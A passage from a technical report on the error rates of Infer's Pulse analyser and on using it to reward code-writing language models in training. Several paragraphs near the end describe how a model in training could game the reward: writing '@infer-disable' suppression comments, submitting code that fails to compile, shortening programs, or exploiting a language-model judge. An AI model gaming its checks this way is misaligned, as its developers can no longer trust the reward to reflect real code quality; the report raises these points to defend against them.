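The tool ignores the changing value of `y` because it doesn't affect whether the loop continues. In 50 million lines of open-source code, the tool found more than 30 previously unreported cases of unintended infinite loops and recursions. In one, a multimedia program stepped through the points of a drawing and failed to advance when a point had an unexpected tag. Ordinary Pulse would have passed all of this code unless the code also contained a memory error.

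Other bugs require new theory before an analyser can report them. Calling `free(array + 1)` is an error, because a program may free a block only by its starting address. Earlier versions of incorrectness separation logic cannot describe this error, since their formulas treat memory as single cells and do not record which cells belong to one block. *Incorrectness Separation Logic with Arrays and Pointer Arithmetic* (Lee and Nakazawa, 2025) adds formulas for arrays and for the first and last addresses of a block. The work is mathematical and does not include an analyser.

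### Unknown functions

An unknown function may belong to a library whose source code is unavailable, or the program may call it through a pointer that the analyser cannot resolve. Pulse has to guess what such a function does. It assumes that the function may have changed anything in memory that it could reach through its arguments. Two procedures adapted from Infer's documentation show the guess failing in opposite directions:

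```c
void unknown(int *p);      /* sets *p to 5, but Pulse lacks the code */

void missed_bug(void) {
    int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
    if (x) unknown(x);
}                          /* a real leak, which Pulse does not report */

void false_alarm(int *x) {
    unknown(x);
    if (*x != 5) {         /* never true */
        int *p = NULL;
        *p = 42;           /* Pulse reports a null dereference */
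    }
}
```

In `missed_bug`, the unknown function might have freed the block, so Pulse stops tracking it. In `false_alarm`, Pulse no longer has a value for `*x` and treats the branch as possible. The new value of `*x` comes from the unknown function rather than from the caller, so Pulse reports the error instead of holding it back as latent.

Pulse-X raised a false alarm of this sort in OpenSSL, which Le and colleagues trace to its source:

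```c
int ossl_do_ex_data_init(OSSL_LIB_CTX *ctx) {
    OSSL_EX_DATA_GLOBAL *global = ossl_lib_ctx_get_ex_data_global(ctx);
    if (global == NULL) return 0;
    global->ex_data_lock = CRYPTO_THREAD_lock_new();
    return global->ex_data_lock != NULL;
}
```

The procedure creates a lock and stores it in a structure that outlasts the call. To find the structure, OpenSSL calls three functions from the system's thread library, and Pulse-X did not have their code. It replaced the unknown result with a fresh variable and treated `global` as a pointer to a block local to this procedure. On that assumption, the program can no longer reach the lock once the procedure returns, so Pulse-X reported a leak.

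Developers could ignore every report that involves unknown code. For OpenSSL, this would have removed all the false alarms that Le and colleagues observed, but also 5 of the 15 real bugs that OpenSSL's maintainers confirmed and fixed. Le and colleagues call the choice an engineering judgement and don't say which option is better. In training, keeping these reports would sometimes penalise sound code for calling a library, while ignoring them would exempt some faulty code because it calls one.

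Describing the missing functions avoids this choice. Infer has options for declaring facts about a function, such as that it allocates memory, frees it, or never returns null. OpenSSL, for example, allocates most of its memory through `CRYPTO_malloc`, which calls the standard `malloc` through a pointer set at run time. After Le and colleagues declared that this one function behaves like `malloc`, Pulse-X automatically inferred the summaries of all OpenSSL's other allocation procedures. But somebody has to write each declaration, and programmers keep writing new libraries.

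The analyser also needs the right version of each procedure. OpenSSL contained two procedures named `app_malloc`, one that stopped the program when memory ran out and one that returned null. Pulse-X reported a null dereference after a call to `app_malloc`, and a maintainer dismissed it as a false alarm because they were thinking of the version that stops. The trace led to the other version, and the maintainer then accepted the bug. If a training environment gave the analyser the wrong version, the analyser could raise a false alarm or miss a real error even if the analysis itself had no fault.

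### Errors that need a caller

A latent error goes unreported if Pulse never analyses a caller that triggers it. Le and colleagues give a real example, OpenSSL's `chopup_args`, which contained these lines:

```c
if (arg->count == 0) {
    arg->count = 20;
    arg->data = (char **)OPENSSL_malloc(sizeof(char *) * arg->count);
}
for (i = 0; i < arg->count; i++)
    arg->data[i] = NULL;
```

If the allocation fails, `arg->data` is null and the loop writes through it. This requires `arg->count` to be 0 at the start, so Pulse-X classified the error as latent. OpenSSL's `main` sets the count to 0 before it calls `chopup_args`, so Pulse-X should have reported the error there. However, the call comes after 20 conditional statements and two loops, and Pulse-X reached its limit on paths before it reached the call. The bug was worth reporting, since OpenSSL's developers had fixed it after an earlier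 version of Infer found it in 2015.

Reporting all latent errors would instead produce many warnings about code that seems harmless. OpenSSL's `file_ctrl` begins by reading a field of its argument, which fails if the argument is null. Pulse-X held this error back too, and years later the developers had not changed the code, presumably because no caller passes null. Pulse-X held back 280 errors in the same version of OpenSSL, and most of those Le and colleagues inspected looked equally harmless.

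A model's answer to a programming task is often a single procedure with no callers. In that case, the code does not record whether callers must pass it a valid pointer. The task description may specify this, but Pulse does not use it.

### Limits on paths and loops

Each branch in a procedure can double the number of paths through it. Twenty independent conditions, as many as came before the call to `chopup_args`, would give $2^{20}$ paths, or about a million, without counting the loops. Pulse keeps only a few of these paths. In version 1.0.0, the default limit was 20 states at each point in a procedure, according to Ko and Oh's *Learning to Boost Disjunctive Static Bug-Finders*. The default limit for loops is three iterations, according to Vanegue and colleagues.

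Infer's manual describes further limits. Developers can make Pulse skip procedures above a certain size, give up on a procedure whose memory description grows too large, or stop after a set time. Pulse also tracks a limited number of array elements and structure fields for each address. Because these cut-offs aren't bugs, the list of reported bugs doesn't show whether Pulse examined a procedure fully or hardly at all.

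Dropping paths does not by itself create false alarms, since the paths that remain are still possible. A limited search can also find bugs that tests are likely to miss. In `www_body`, a 426-line OpenSSL procedure, Pulse-X found a leak that occurs only when an earlier allocation has failed. The leak had been there for nearly three years.

Higher iteration limits bring more reports, but how many more depends on the code. On a set of benchmark programs, Vanegue and colleagues found 14 infinite loops with three iterations and only one more with 20, which supports their view that most bugs need few iterations. OpenSSL fits that view less well. The default of three iterations produced 12 alerts in 86 seconds, while 10 iterations produced 21 in 97 seconds and 20 produced 27 in 157 seconds, though not every alert was a bug.

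### Which paths Infer keeps

When Pulse has more states than its limit allows, it must choose which to keep. Ko and Oh explain that version 1.0.0 sorted them by the form of their path conditions and kept the first 20. The order depends on how the programmer wrote the code and always puts certain branches last, so Pulse consistently misses bugs in those branches.

A leak in BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, shows what a clean report can miss. The program allocates a block and passes it to a second procedure, which should add it to a list. If the second procedure fails to allocate a list entry, the program loses the block. These two lines of code have more than two million distinct paths, and 7 percent of them leak. Twenty paths drawn at random would include a leaking one about three times in four, but Infer, which explores paths in a fixed order, missed the bug.

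Ko and Oh replaced this order with a learned one. They ran Infer repeatedly on open-source C programs, recorded which states led to alarms, and trained a classifier to predict whether a new state would do so. The classifier uses simple features, such as the type of instruction, the length of the path condition and the number of function calls that Infer skipped. They then analysed 15 other programs of 57,000 to 701,000 lines:

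| How Infer chose states | States kept | Alarms | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 5 | 1,160 | 659 |
| Original order | 20 (default) | 1,415 | 5,444 |
| Original order | 60 | 1,637 | 39,684 |
| One learned classifier | 5 | 1,668 | 875 |
| Best of three classifiers for each program | 10 | 2,804 | 3,764 |

Infer raised more alarms with one classifier and five states than with the original order and 60 states, and it took about a forty-fifth of the time. The original order was only slightly better than chance. With five states, Infer raised 1,160 alarms using that order and an average of 1,068 when it kept states at random. Keeping more states did not always produce more alarms. On the web server httpd, the original order gave 473 alarms with 20 states and 466 with 40.

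The learned order also lost some alarms. Ko and Oh compared Infer's leak alarms under two settings, the original order with 60 states and the three classifiers with 10 states. The classifiers produced 1,621 new alarms but missed 501 of the original 1,525, or 33 percent. A third of the new alarms came from one program, the text editor Vim, for which the original order had produced none.

These are counts of alarms, and Ko and Oh did not check how many were real bugs. They argue that the choice of paths should not change the rate of false alarms, because Infer still applies the same rules to each path. That is reasonable for any single path, but a classifier trained to find alarms may lead Infer to many alarms with the same cause. Ko and Oh show two alarms from httpd that concern the same allocation function, so they are either both real or both false. That function takes a memory pool as an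 argument, and programs usually free a pool all at once, so both may well be false.

When the checker is used for training, a learned order of analysis would give it a trained network's weakness, though developers chose the checker because it lacked that weakness. The classifier cannot add a false bug report, but it can steer the analysis away from a real bug, and it was trained on human-written code.

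### Numbers and shared addresses

An analyser follows a branch only if the branch's condition can be true, which often depends on arithmetic. Pulse-X decides this with a prover for rational numbers, that is, whole numbers and fractions of any size. Real machines use integers with a fixed number of digits, which wrap around or overflow when they grow too large. The difference matters in procedures like these:

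```c
int read_number(void);          /* unknown function */
int g;

void wraps(void) {
    int *p = &g;
    unsigned n = read_number();
    if (n + 1 < n) p = NULL;    /* true for the largest unsigned number */
    *p = 1;
}

void halves(void) {
    int *p = &g;
    int n = read_number();
    if (2 * n == 1) p = NULL;   /* true only if n is one half */
    *p = 1;
}
```

Adding 1 to a rational number always makes it larger, so the prover would rule out the failing branch of `wraps`, and the analyser would miss a real bug. In `halves`, the prover would accept $n = 1/2$, and the analyser could report an error that no machine can produce. Le and colleagues warn about such false alarms, although all those they encountered in practice came from unknown code. Pulse uses a custom-built solver, so developers should run small cases like these on their version of Infer before assuming it behaves like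 Pulse-X.

Summaries also assume that certain addresses differ, as the summary of `free_both` does. Pulse can make an extra summary for a call whose arguments overlap, but not for every overlap. For example, if a procedure frees two elements of an array and a caller stores the same address in both, Pulse may be unable to express the overlap. According to Infer's developer documentation, Pulse's descriptions of overlaps do not support aliases found through array accesses. Infer's *Module Specialization.Pulse* mentions another failure, in which Pulse detects an overlap but cannot state it as an equality between parameters. In such cases the ordinary summary does not fit the call, and Pulse can miss errors in that call. Support for more kinds of overlap would reduce these misses further.

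### What engineering cannot fix

Improving the analyser can't supply information that the code lacks. `largest` is wrong because it doesn't do what its caller needs, and whether `deref` is right depends on what its callers guarantee. Someone has to provide that information separately, as tests, a specification or example callers.

Even a complete logic doesn't let an analyser find every bug. Lee and Nakazawa prove that their logic is relatively complete, meaning it can prove every true statement about which states and errors a program can reach. The theorem assumes an oracle that decides whether one formula entails another, and it allows formulas with infinitely many cases. A real analyser has neither the oracle nor unlimited time. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it contains an error, so an analyser that always finishes and never reports an impossible error must miss some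 real ones. Higher limits and better path selection change which bugs it misses and how many.

Developers can still find out how much of a program a clean report covers. One Infer option logs where Pulse's coverage stops, and the stored summaries list the unknown functions that Pulse skipped. A clean report on a short procedure is fairly good evidence against manifest errors of the types Pulse checks, provided that Pulse followed every path and skipped no calls. If Pulse stopped at the first loop, the report gives little evidence about the code beyond that point.

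## Measured rates of missed bugs and false alarms

Researchers can count missed bugs only in code whose bugs they already know, and someone has to judge each report to count false alarms. Both take a lot of work, so the published studies are fairly small. Nearly all of them tested Infer's old engine. The closest thing to a test of Pulse is an experiment by Le and colleagues, who ran Pulse-X, a related research tool, on two versions of OpenSSL.

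### Pulse-X and Infer on OpenSSL

The first version, 1.0.1h, was several years old, so Le and colleagues could check whether OpenSSL's developers had since fixed each reported problem. The developers had fixed 19 of the 26 problems that Pulse-X reported (73 percent) and 39 of the 80 reported by Infer, which still used the original engine at the time (49 percent).

Pulse-X was the more accurate tool, but Infer found twice as many bugs that developers fixed. The tools had only eight of these bugs in common, so together they reported 50, of which Pulse-X reported 38 percent. Its true recall (the share of all real bugs that it reports) can only be lower, because the 50 exclude bugs that both tools missed.

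Much of the difference comes from latent errors. Pulse-X classified all 41 of Infer's unfixed reports as latent, and it held back 280 latent errors in total. This spared developers many useless reports but also hid some real bugs. In 2015, OpenSSL's developers had fixed 15 bugs that Infer reported. Pulse-X reported four of them and classified five more as latent. The newer Infer also reported only four of the 15, so error rates can evidently change a good deal between versions of the same tool. Le and colleagues do not know why it no longer reported the other 11.

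Accuracy also depended on the type of bug. The developers had fixed all 12 null dereferences that Pulse-X reported, but only seven of the 14 leaks. This fits the reporting rules, since Pulse-X reports leaks even when they are latent. The sample is small, though, and a tool whose null-dereference reports were right only 78 percent of the time would still get 12 out of 12 right about once in 20 tries.

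The second version, a test release of OpenSSL 3.0.0, had no later history to check the reports against, so Le and colleagues went through Pulse-X's 30 reports by hand. They thought 15 were real and ten were probably false alarms, and they could not decide about the other five. They sent the 15 to OpenSSL's maintainers, who accepted all of them, including five that involved unknown functions. If the team was right about the ten, between half and two thirds of the reports were real. Infer made 116 reports on the same code. The team noticed more than 40 likely false alarms among them and did not check the rest, so at least a third were probably false.

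These rates look poor beside the older version's, but another tool did far worse on OpenSSL. Le and colleagues cite UC-KLEE, an earlier analyser that also examines procedures without their callers. It found five real leaks there and raised 267 false alarms.

### Why a fix rate does not measure accuracy

Precision is the share of reports that describe a real bug. Facebook has mostly published fix rates instead, because judging every report in a large and changing codebase would take too long. The two measures can differ widely, as they have at Facebook.

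Facebook first ran Infer every night on the whole codebase of its Android app. The Infer team looked through the results and believed that fewer than 20 percent were false alarms. They assigned 20 to 30 reports to the developers who seemed best placed to handle them, but the developers acted on almost none. The team then had Infer comment on each code change during review. The analysis and its false alarm rate had not changed, but the fix rate rose from near 0 to over 70 percent.

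Facebook's developers gave two explanations, neither of which concerns whether the reported bug was real. First, a report from the nightly run interrupted their current work and made them recall code they had left behind, whereas during review they were already thinking about that code. Second, a nightly report could reach someone who had never worked on the faulty part, or concern code whose author had left the company.

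A fix rate can also be higher than precision. During review, Facebook counts a report as acted on if the developer updates the change and the report disappears. A developer who rewrites correct code to satisfy the tool adds to the fix rate. The OpenSSL change that followed Infer's 61-step trace may be an example. Comparisons with later versions, like the one for OpenSSL 1.0.1h, have similar problems. Some of the unfixed reports concerned procedures that OpenSSL had since removed, so a real bug in one of them would count as unfixed.

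The best figure for Pulse itself is a fix rate. Le and colleagues report that Meta enabled Pulse's null-pointer checks on codebases with millions of lines, and that developers fixed over 80 percent of the reported issues during review. A very high false alarm rate is therefore unlikely, since reviewers would have objected. But the figure comes from tens of bugs, all null dereferences. In a training loop, every report changes the reward without anyone deciding whether it deserves attention, so the relevant measure is precision, the share of reports that are real bugs, rather than the fix rate.

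### How many known bugs Infer finds

Four studies ran Infer, along with other tools, on programs with known bugs:

| Study | Version of Infer | Known bugs | Infer found | Several tools together found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habib and Pradel (2018) | From 2018 or earlier | 594 Java bugs of all kinds | At most 27 | About 27 |
| Tomassi and Rubio-González | Old engine, default settings | 102 null-pointer failures in Java | 10 | 30 |
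| Lipp and colleagues | 0.14.0 | 192 vulnerabilities, mostly in C | Less than 14 to 30%, depending on the counting rule | 31 to 70% |
| Hassler and colleagues | 1.1.0 | 112 vulnerabilities in C and C++ | 2 | 12 |

The Java bugs come from Habib and Pradel's *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), which covers 15 projects and three analysers, including Infer. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tools in that study found only 4.5 percent of the bugs. The rate is low partly because many of the bugs were specific to one application, like the mistake in `largest`, and no general-purpose checker looks for them.

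A fairer test limits the bugs to a type that Infer does look for. Tomassi and Rubio-González (2021), in *On the Real-World Effectiveness of Static Bug Detectors*, collected 102 cases in which a Java program really had crashed on a null pointer, and ran five tools on them. Infer found ten. All ten involved more than one procedure, which is where Infer should have an advantage, but it missed many others of the same kind. One of the missed bugs was a reversed check:

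```java
if (channel == null) {
    channel.write(response, remoteAddress);
}
```

SpotBugs, a simpler tool, caught this bug because the check implies that `channel` is null on the next line. The old Infer engine did not use such checks as evidence. Pulse might not report the bug either, because it is latent, meaning that the error occurs only if the caller passes a null channel.

Infer also produced about 60 null-pointer warnings for each program it analysed. Tomassi and Rubio-González matched only a handful of these to the known bugs. The rest are not necessarily false alarms, since some may point to real bugs that nobody had recorded.

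*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six tools on 27 C programs with 192 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. It scored the tools by four rules. Under the most generous, a tool found a vulnerability if it reported anything in one of the affected functions. Under the strictest, it had to report the right class of bug in all of them. The best single tool, a commercial one, missed 47 percent of the vulnerabilities under the most generous rule and 80 percent under the strictest. The best combinations of tools missed 30 to 69 percent.

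Infer was among the three weakest tools. It found a smaller share of the vulnerabilities than the second-best tool, which found about 30 percent by the generous rule and 14 percent by the strict one. Lipp and colleagues show Infer's exact share only in a chart. Under all four rules, Infer did worse than Flawfinder, which searches a program's text for calls to risky functions such as `strcpy`, although the two tools flagged about the same number of functions.

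The best combinations of tools flagged an additional 15 percent of all functions, although only 0.4 percent of the functions contained a known vulnerability. A developer who added more analysers to a reward to catch more bugs would probably also penalise far more sound code.

Even the generous upper estimate for Infer may be too high. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) repeated the test with five tools and 112 vulnerabilities. When reports were matched to bugs automatically, by function and type, the tools together found 40. Two researchers then each spent about 20 hours reading all 424 reports in the affected functions and judging whether a code reviewer could have identified the bug from the report. Only 35 reports passed, and they covered 12 bugs, less than a third of the automatic count. Infer found two of the 112 vulnerabilities,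 or 1.8 percent.

Infer's 2 percent recall on these vulnerabilities does not measure its recall on everything it checks. Many of the vulnerabilities were out-of-bounds memory accesses, and Hassler and colleagues attribute much of Infer's poor result to its weakness at detecting these. The bugs had also survived in mature, widely used software until somebody found and published them. The researchers checked only whether each of the 424 reports described the known bug, so the 35 matches do not establish a precision of 8 percent.

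Infer does far better on artificial bugs. Lipp and colleagues cite an evaluation in which it found 79 percent of the bugs, averaged over four categories, in the Juliet test suite, a collection of small programs with planted errors. Planted errors usually change a single instruction and are easy to spot. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), who compared Java analysers, likewise warn that the choice of dataset and method affects such results. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a claim that an analyser finds most bugs unless they know where the bugs came from.

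### Evidence from AI-written code

None of these studies used code from a language model. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of AI-written and human code. It covers 8,918 C++ programs for 851 competitive programming tasks. People wrote 1,695 of the programs, and three models that anyone can download (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote the rest. All three models are well behind the best current ones.

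The team ran two static analysers, cppcheck and clang-tidy, on every program. They also ran the programs that compiled on the tasks' public tests, with sanitizers turned on. Finally they used ESBMC, a bounded model checker, which considers every possible input but follows each loop for only a limited number of steps. They did not test Infer. The share of programs that each check flagged was:

| Check | AI-written | Human |
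|---|---|---|
| cppcheck | 38% | 45% |
| clang-tidy | 30% | 59% |
| Sanitizers (programs that compiled) | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC (programs with a verdict) | 57% | 60% |

AI-written code appeared at least as safe as human code in static analysis, but it was more than three times as likely to fail under the sanitizers. Part of that gap arose because the AI-written programs were worse in general and failed more tests. After Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for this, AI-written programs still had about twice the odds of a runtime fault.

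Despite this result, static analysis may still be able to distinguish dangerous code from safe code. Most of cppcheck's findings concerned code quality, such as values that a program stores and never uses, and the number of findings depended strongly on the program's length. Anyone who uses an analyser to compute a reward should count only the types of report they care about, or the model may learn to write shorter programs.

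Even if Pulse caught every null dereference and use of freed memory, it would catch faults in at most about 7 percent of the AI-written programs that the sanitizers flagged. Null dereferences occurred in 0.59 percent of the AI-written programs that compiled, and uses of freed memory in 0.06 percent. Integer overflow occurred in 5.05 percent, and reads or writes outside a dynamically allocated block in 2.39 percent, but Pulse's memory checks cover neither. These were competition programs, which are short and do little manual memory management, so the proportion could be much higher in, say, server code.

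Excluding programs that failed any test removed most of the faults that the sanitizers could detect. Among programs that passed every test, 14 of 764 AI-written ones (1.8 percent) triggered a sanitizer, compared with 27 of 748 human-written ones (3.6 percent). The AI-written group was more heavily selected, since only 19 percent of the AI-written programs tested passed everything, against 75 percent of the human-written ones. But any training loop that rewards passing tests selects programs in the same way, so an analyser added to such a loop would find few of these faults left. To be useful, it would have to find faults on inputs that the tests don't try, which the sanitizers could not detect.

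Looking for such faults risks false alarms. ESBMC flagged 60 percent of the human programs for which it reached a verdict, although all of them were accepted solutions. Many of its examples used inputs that the task rules out, such as a huge negative list length. Pulse doesn't account for a task's input limits either. If a program reads a value from its input and fails only when that value is forbidden, Pulse may report the error as manifest because the value doesn't come from a caller.

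Other work on AI-written C is less useful for measuring error rates. Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) ran static analysis on C and C++ code from ten models and found a worrying number of weaknesses, but a count of reports includes false alarms and leaves out the bugs the analysis missed. Jarrin, Antonie and Chaturvedi (2026), in *The Reliability Gap*, used a better design for measuring error rates, combining static and runtime checks on AI-written C in the context of programming courses.

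### Rates to plan with

| Rate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, vulnerabilities in mature C and C++ programs | About 2% with matches checked by hand; below 14 to 30% with automatic matching | Infer 1.1.0 and 0.14.0 |
| Recall, null-pointer failures in Java | About 10% | Infer's old engine |
| Recall, small planted bugs | About 80% | An older Infer on the Juliet suite |
| False alarms, Pulse-X | 33 to 50% of reports | OpenSSL 3.0.0, judged by hand |
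| False alarms, Infer's old engine | Under 20% by the Infer team's own estimate; at least a third on OpenSSL 3.0.0 | Facebook's Android app; OpenSSL |
| Reports that developers leave unfixed, Pulse | Under 20% | Null dereferences in review at Meta |
| Either rate, Pulse on AI-written code | No figure from any of these studies | |

The recall figures are the least likely to carry over to AI-written code. Known vulnerabilities in mature software are the bugs that earlier reviews and tests failed to catch, while a model's first draft also contains simple mistakes that nobody has yet removed. Infer may find a larger share of those, and its recall on fresh code could lie anywhere between its recall on real bugs and its recall on planted ones. But the types of fault may also differ, as they did in the competition programs. For planning, it is safer to assume that Pulse will miss most memory bugs.

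False alarms depend partly on coding habits that models may not share with people. Developers tune analysers in response to complaints from human users. Cui and colleagues studied 350 confirmed errors in three Java analysers. They left out some complaints about SpotBugs because its developers had dismissed the example programs as code a human was unlikely to write, but a model might well write such programs.

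The share of false alarms also depends on how common bugs are, even if the analyser treats each program exactly as before. Let $p$ be the share of programs with a bug of the types the analyser checks, $r$ its recall, and $f$ the share of sound programs that it flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose the analyser finds 30 percent of the buggy programs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the bug-free ones. If 10 percent of programs have a bug, 77 percent of its reports are correct. That share falls to 38 percent if 2 percent of programs have a bug, and to 13 percent if 0.5 percent do.

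Precision measured on human code, or on a model before training, can therefore be much higher than precision later in training. If training works and the model writes fewer of these bugs, a growing share of the remaining reports will be false alarms. Developers would have to remeasure precision during training by having someone judge a random sample of recent reports. A sample of 100 would usually give an estimate within about ten percentage points of the true figure.

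## Running the analyser on generated code

Error rates also depend on how developers run the analyser. Infer normally runs on a project with a build command, but a model often outputs a single procedure, without the types it uses or any code that calls it. Developers have to supply what is missing, and their choices affect which bugs Infer can find and which false alarms it raises.

### Compiling the sample

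Developers first have to choose a language that Infer supports. Infer's manual describes it as a tool for Java and the C family. Infer also accepts build commands for Python, Rust, Swift and Erlang, but the studies of its error rates cover only Java, C and C++. By default, Infer reports the type of memory leak it associates with C but not the type it associates with C++, so developers who train models on C++ have to turn on reports of the C++ type.

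Infer gathers code by running alongside an ordinary build. For one C file, the command could be:

```
infer run --pulse-only --jobs 1 --no-suppressions -- clang -c sample.c
```

The build command follows the lone `--`. `--pulse-only` turns off Infer's other default checkers, including one that reports values a program stores but never uses. `--jobs 1` avoids the differences between runs that parallel jobs can cause.

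Training also needs the `--no-suppressions` option. Normally, Infer hides a report if the line has a comment with the keyword `@infer-disable` and the type of bug. Other comments do not affect Infer's results, but a model that learned to write these could remove reports without changing the code. Infer also reads settings from a file named `.inferconfig` in the current folder or any folder above it, so developers should run it where the model cannot create files.

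Many samples may not compile. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Whose fault is it anyway?*, removed functions from open-source C projects and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o regenerate each one five times. The prompt contained the function's header, a comment describing it, and about 100 lines of code on either side of a call to it. About 35 percent of the attempts compiled for 49 functions with a history of memory bugs, compared with about 80 percent for 53 functions without one, which were mostly shorter. Current models are far more capable, so their rates are probably higher.

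Infer reports nothing for a program that does not compile, because it has nothing to analyse. Developers have to score such a program separately from a clean one, or a model could avoid reports by writing broken code. They should also supply the headers and type definitions that the task assumes, so that any failure to compile is the model's fault.

A bare declaration of a library function is enough for the sample to compile, but Pulse then treats the function as unknown. Developers can instead write a stub, a short stand-in for the real code that has to behave like the original in every way that affects memory. If a stub for an allocator never returns null, for example, Pulse will miss every null dereference that follows a failed allocation.

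### A procedure without callers

A procedure submitted alone may contain only latent errors, which Pulse holds back until a caller triggers them. Lin and colleagues found a case in GPAC, a multimedia program. In simplified form, the code was:

```c
/* written by the model */
int add_sample(const char *data, int length) {
    char *packet = new_packet(length);
    if (!packet) return -1;
    memcpy(packet, data, length);      /* reads through data */
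    return 0;
}

/* existing code, which a loop calls once per frame */
void show_frame(struct reader *r) {
    add_sample(r->data, r->length);
    free(r->data);
    r->data = NULL;
    r->length = 0;
}
```

If the loop reaches `show_frame` twice without loading new data, the second call passes a null pointer to `add_sample`. Pulse reports this only when it analyses the procedure that contains the loop. Had the model submitted `add_sample` alone, Pulse would have reported nothing. (The length is also zero on the second call, so the copy would usually do no harm, although the C standard has long forbidden it.)

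Developers can deal with missing callers in three ways:

| Remedy | What developers supply | Effect on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Write a caller | One caller for each task | Few if the caller respects the task's input limits, many if it passes impossible values |
| Insert the procedure into a real project | A project that builds | Few from impossible calls, some from the project's unknown functions |
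| Count some latent errors | A rule for choosing them | Many, often for omitting a null check that no caller needs |

A written caller works best if it leaves inputs open within the limits of the task. The procedure `store(n, p)`, described earlier, dereferences a null pointer whenever `n` is positive. This caller should make Pulse report the error:

```c
int read_number(void);                 /* unknown function: any integer */

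void task_caller(void) {
    int cell = 0;
    int n = read_number();
    if (n < 0 || n > 1000) return;     /* limits stated in the task */
    store(n, &cell);
}
```

Because `n` comes from an unknown function, Pulse's analysis covers every value that passes the check, and the error no longer depends on anything outside `task_caller`. The check on `n` prevents reports about inputs the task forbids, and the valid pointer prevents reports about null arguments. If the caller passed null instead, Pulse would report every procedure that relies on a valid pointer, including harmless ones like `deref`.

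A task's unit tests can also serve as callers, but they pass fixed values, so Pulse follows only the paths those values take. Running the same tests with a sanitizer would check those paths more reliably. Le and colleagues note that fuzzing tools, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs, can generate artificial main programs to reach code deep inside a library. Some of these programs set up situations that never arise, and programmers regard the resulting bugs as false. A person should therefore review each caller, and the model in training should not write it. Review is practical because one caller serves every attempt at the same task.

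Inserting the procedure into a real project avoids invented callers. Lin and colleagues did this with every function that compiled, and ran Pulse on the whole project. They also looked for bugs by hand, comparing how each generated function handled pointers with how the original did. For the 53 functions without known bugs, the results were:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that compiled | 211 of 265 | 218 of 265 |
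| Manifest bugs | 84 | 75 |
| Manifest bugs that Pulse reported | 74 | 64 |
| Latent bugs | 99 | 107 |

The third row follows from another result in the same experiment. Lin and colleagues built a tool, SILC, that adds a protective wrapper around a generated function to block the bugs Pulse reports. SILC blocked every bug Pulse reported, so its failures, which the team lists by project, are the bugs Pulse missed.

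Pulse reported 138 of 159 bugs, or 87 percent, which supports the idea that an analyser does better on fresh code than on bugs that have survived years of review. But this figure probably overestimates recall, because the list of bugs came partly from Pulse's own reports, it covers only null dereferences, leaks and uses of freed memory, and more than half of the bugs were in GPAC. Lin and colleagues do not report how many false alarms there were.

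The third remedy is to turn on Infer's latent issue types, which requires no callers. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, 206 latent bugs remained even with each project's real callers present, so counting them all would have more than doubled the number of reports. Le and colleagues considered a narrower rule for Pulse-X. The rule leaves out errors that occur only if memory was already freed when the function starts, and null dereferences whose only condition is that the pointer was null. It would still have added the 280 mostly harmless errors that Pulse-X held back in OpenSSL, more than 23 times the number of manifest errors.

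Counting latent null dereferences would also reward a model for checking every pointer it receives. Lin and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o already added unnecessary checks. For short, self-contained tasks, the best remedy is probably to supply a reviewed caller. Tasks drawn from real projects already have callers.

### Describing a project's own allocators

Large projects usually allocate and free memory through their own functions. When Pulse cannot determine what one of these functions does, as with OpenSSL's `CRYPTO_malloc`, developers have to declare its behaviour. The options for this are rather rigid. For example, a function declared to be like `free` should take the pointer as its first argument, according to Infer's manual, but some projects' functions don't.

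A big project can have hundreds of these functions, too many to declare by hand. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Memory Leaks in C/C++ Programs via Neuro-Symbolic Augmented Static Analysis*, automated the work with a pipeline named MemHint:

1. A language model reads each function, along with up to five of the functions it calls, and labels it an allocator, a deallocator or neither.
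2. Z3, a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, checks each label. An allocator must have at least one possible path on which it allocates memory and returns it, and a deallocator at least one on which it frees its argument.
3. Infer and another analyser, CodeQL, run with the surviving labels.
4. Z3 discards warnings about paths that it finds impossible, and a stronger language model judges the rest.

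On eight projects totalling 3.6 million lines of code, Infer 1.2.0 found three real leaks by itself and 31 as part of the MemHint pipeline. With both analysers, the pipeline found 54. Huang and colleagues failed to trigger one of these, in OpenSSL, in 24 hours of fuzzing with 9.8 billion test inputs. A static analyser can therefore add information to a training loop that already runs tests, provided it is given a description of how the project manages memory.

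But the vast majority of the raw warnings were false. With the labels, Infer raised 2,078 warnings on OpenSSL. Z3 cut these to 351, and the language model then cut them to 27, of which six were real leaks. Across six of the projects, Infer raised 4,348 warnings and the pipeline confirmed 30 leaks. The filters may have discarded some real leaks too, but a reward based on the raw warnings would almost certainly have penalised mostly sound code.

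The labels may cause some of the false alarms, because the Z3 check needs only one path that fits the label. A function that creates an object on the first call and returns the same object on every later call could pass as an allocator, although its callers should not free it. A function that frees an object only when nothing else is using it could pass as a deallocator, and an analyser might then report a use after free that cannot happen.

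Developers can still use the first half of MemHint in training. The labels depend only on the library, so developers can generate them once, correct them by hand for the functions that the tasks use, and freeze them before training starts. The final filter is less suitable because it uses a language model to assess every warning, which would bring back a judge that the model in training might learn to exploit.

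### Counting only new reports

The analyser usually reports issues in a real project before a model changes anything, and the model should not lose reward for these. Infer's `reportdiff` command compares the reports on two versions of a project and identifies the new ones. At Facebook, the comparison uses the bug type and the parts of the message that do not depend on the bug's location, so an old report does not count as new just because the code has moved to a different line.

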